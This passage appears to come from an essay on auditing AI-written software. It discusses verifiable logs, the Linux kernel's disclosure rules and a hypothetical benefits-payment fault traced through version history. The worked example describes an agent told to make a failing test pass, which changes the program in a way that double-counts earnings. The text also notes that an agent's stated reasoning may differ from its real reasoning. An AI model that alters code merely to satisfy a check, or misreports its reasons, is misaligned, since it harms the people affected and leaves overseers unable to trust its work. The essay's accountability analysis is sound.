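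A developer could also edit its logs before handing them over. On the Reproducible Builds mailing list, Colin Winter observed that most record-keeping rules require companies to keep logs but not to make them verifiable, so an auditor has to trust the company under audit. A signature reveals changes made after signing, but a company can sign a log it has already edited. Publishing a hash of each day's log in a public list would help. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but the company could no longer rewrite March's log without detection after a complaint arrived in June. The company could still omit events from the log before publishing its hash.

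Linux kernel developers want much less detail. Their *AI Coding Assistants* policy requires the person who submits AI-generated code to review all of it and take full responsibility for it, and forbids AI agents from signing for it. Contributors mark such code with the line "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). Until July 2026, the line also had to name the model and version. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed dropping both details as free advertising that added "little or no useful information".

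Another developer, quoted in a reply by Pinchart (2026), thought it more relevant to know how much a contributor had relied on AI, from using it to translate a message to letting it write everything and not understanding the result. At least one maintainer had been removing the labels, according to an email in the discussion of Brauner's proposal.

The kernel's approach is reasonable where a named person has read the code and can answer questions about it. It would leave an investigator with almost nothing at a company like StrongDM, which has no such person.

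### Code that is too hard to follow

An inspector can have the complete source code of the right program and still be unable to understand it. One expert would need 75 working days to read a 60,000-line program at 800 lines a day, the rate Depierre considered realistic. An AI agent can write that much code in about a week, and it can repeat the same rule in six places with slight differences each time.

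The Linux kernel's licence defines source code as the form of a program that people prefer to edit. Scrambled code clearly fails that test, but a tangled program that only AI agents edit may pass it, because no better version exists. Anyone who requires disclosure should therefore ask separately for readability, including meaningful names, one place for each rule, and a guide to how the parts fit together.

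Evidence about how well people understand AI-written code is weaker than evidence about how many faults they catch. The LeadDev survey measured only how confident people were that they understood the code, and confident people can be wrong. A better measure would be to ask people what the program will do with an unfamiliar case, then run the program to check their answers.

Inspectors can ask an AI system to explain the code, but its explanation may be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. For example, it may repeat a misleading comment like the one in Selenium that AI reviewers believed. The agent that wrote the code may also give an unreliable account. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent's visible reasoning may differ from the reasoning that produced its actions.

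An expert can test an explanation by using it to predict the program's results in randomly chosen cases. If all 20 of 20 predictions are correct, the expert can be 95% confident that the explanation works for at least 86% of similar cases. It may still fail in an unusual case, so if the dispute is about one, the expert should run that case too.

### A wrong benefit payment

Suppose a benefits office uses a closed program that AI agents wrote and no person has read. The benefit is £700 a month, minus 50p for every pound the claimant earns above £400. In May a claimant earns £900 and should receive £450, but gets only £50. Her employer had reported earnings of £800 and then corrected the figure to £900. The program added the two figures and calculated her benefit from earnings of £1,700.

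She appeals, and eight months later the vendor gives her expert the current source code. By then, the vendor has repaired the fault without announcing it. The expert enters earnings of £800 and the correction to £900, and the program returns £450. This shows that the payment was wrong under the vendor's own rules, but not why. The vendor can suggest that the office entered the wrong earnings. If the fault were still in the code, the expert could point to the line that adds the reports together, though the vendor might say that a different version was running in May.

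Suppose the expert also gets the source of the May version, with everything needed to rebuild it, and the office has a trustworthy record of the hash of the program it ran that month. The expert's build has the same hash and, given the two earnings reports the office received, returns £50. The expert has established that the program caused the error and can show the tribunal the faulty line, but still can't tell how the fault got there or whether anyone knew about it.

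An inspector can answer more of these questions with the full record. In February, the program replaced each earnings report with the next one. This was right for corrections but wrong for people with two jobs, because the second employer's report overwrote the first. A test for this case failed. On 3 March, someone at the vendor told an agent to make the test pass, and the agent changed the program to add all reports together. An AI reviewer warned that corrected earnings would now count twice. A product manager approved the change four minutes later without answering the warning.

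The tribunal can now see that the fault was an accident at first, but that the vendor ignored a clear warning. If the office's specification had required the vendor to add all reports, much of the blame would move to the office. The version history shows when the fault began and ended, so the office can search its payment records for everyone whose employer sent a correction in that period, most of whom probably don't know they received too little.

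Even the full record can't show whether the manager read the warning before approving the change, and the agent's stated reason for adding the reports may not be the real one. The claimant doesn't need to settle either point to get her £400, but both would matter if the office sued the vendor.

### What to preserve

For a program that makes decisions about people, the developer and the organisation that uses it should between them keep:

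- the source of every released version, with its build instructions, tools and components, to establish what the program did and let an expert rebuild it
- a dated hash of every binary, or attestation records for a hosted service, in a log that the developer can't rewrite, to establish which version was running
- the data that the program received and the result it gave in each case, to establish what happened to this person and who else was affected
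- the specification and prompts, to establish what people asked for
- the model's name, version and settings, and the agents' logs, to establish how the code came to be as it is
- the tests and reviewers' findings, including deleted tests and dismissed warnings, to establish what the developer knew or could have known
- the name of the person who approved each change and what they examined, to establish who was responsible
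- a readable guide to the program's structure and rules, so that an expert can answer these questions in weeks instead of months
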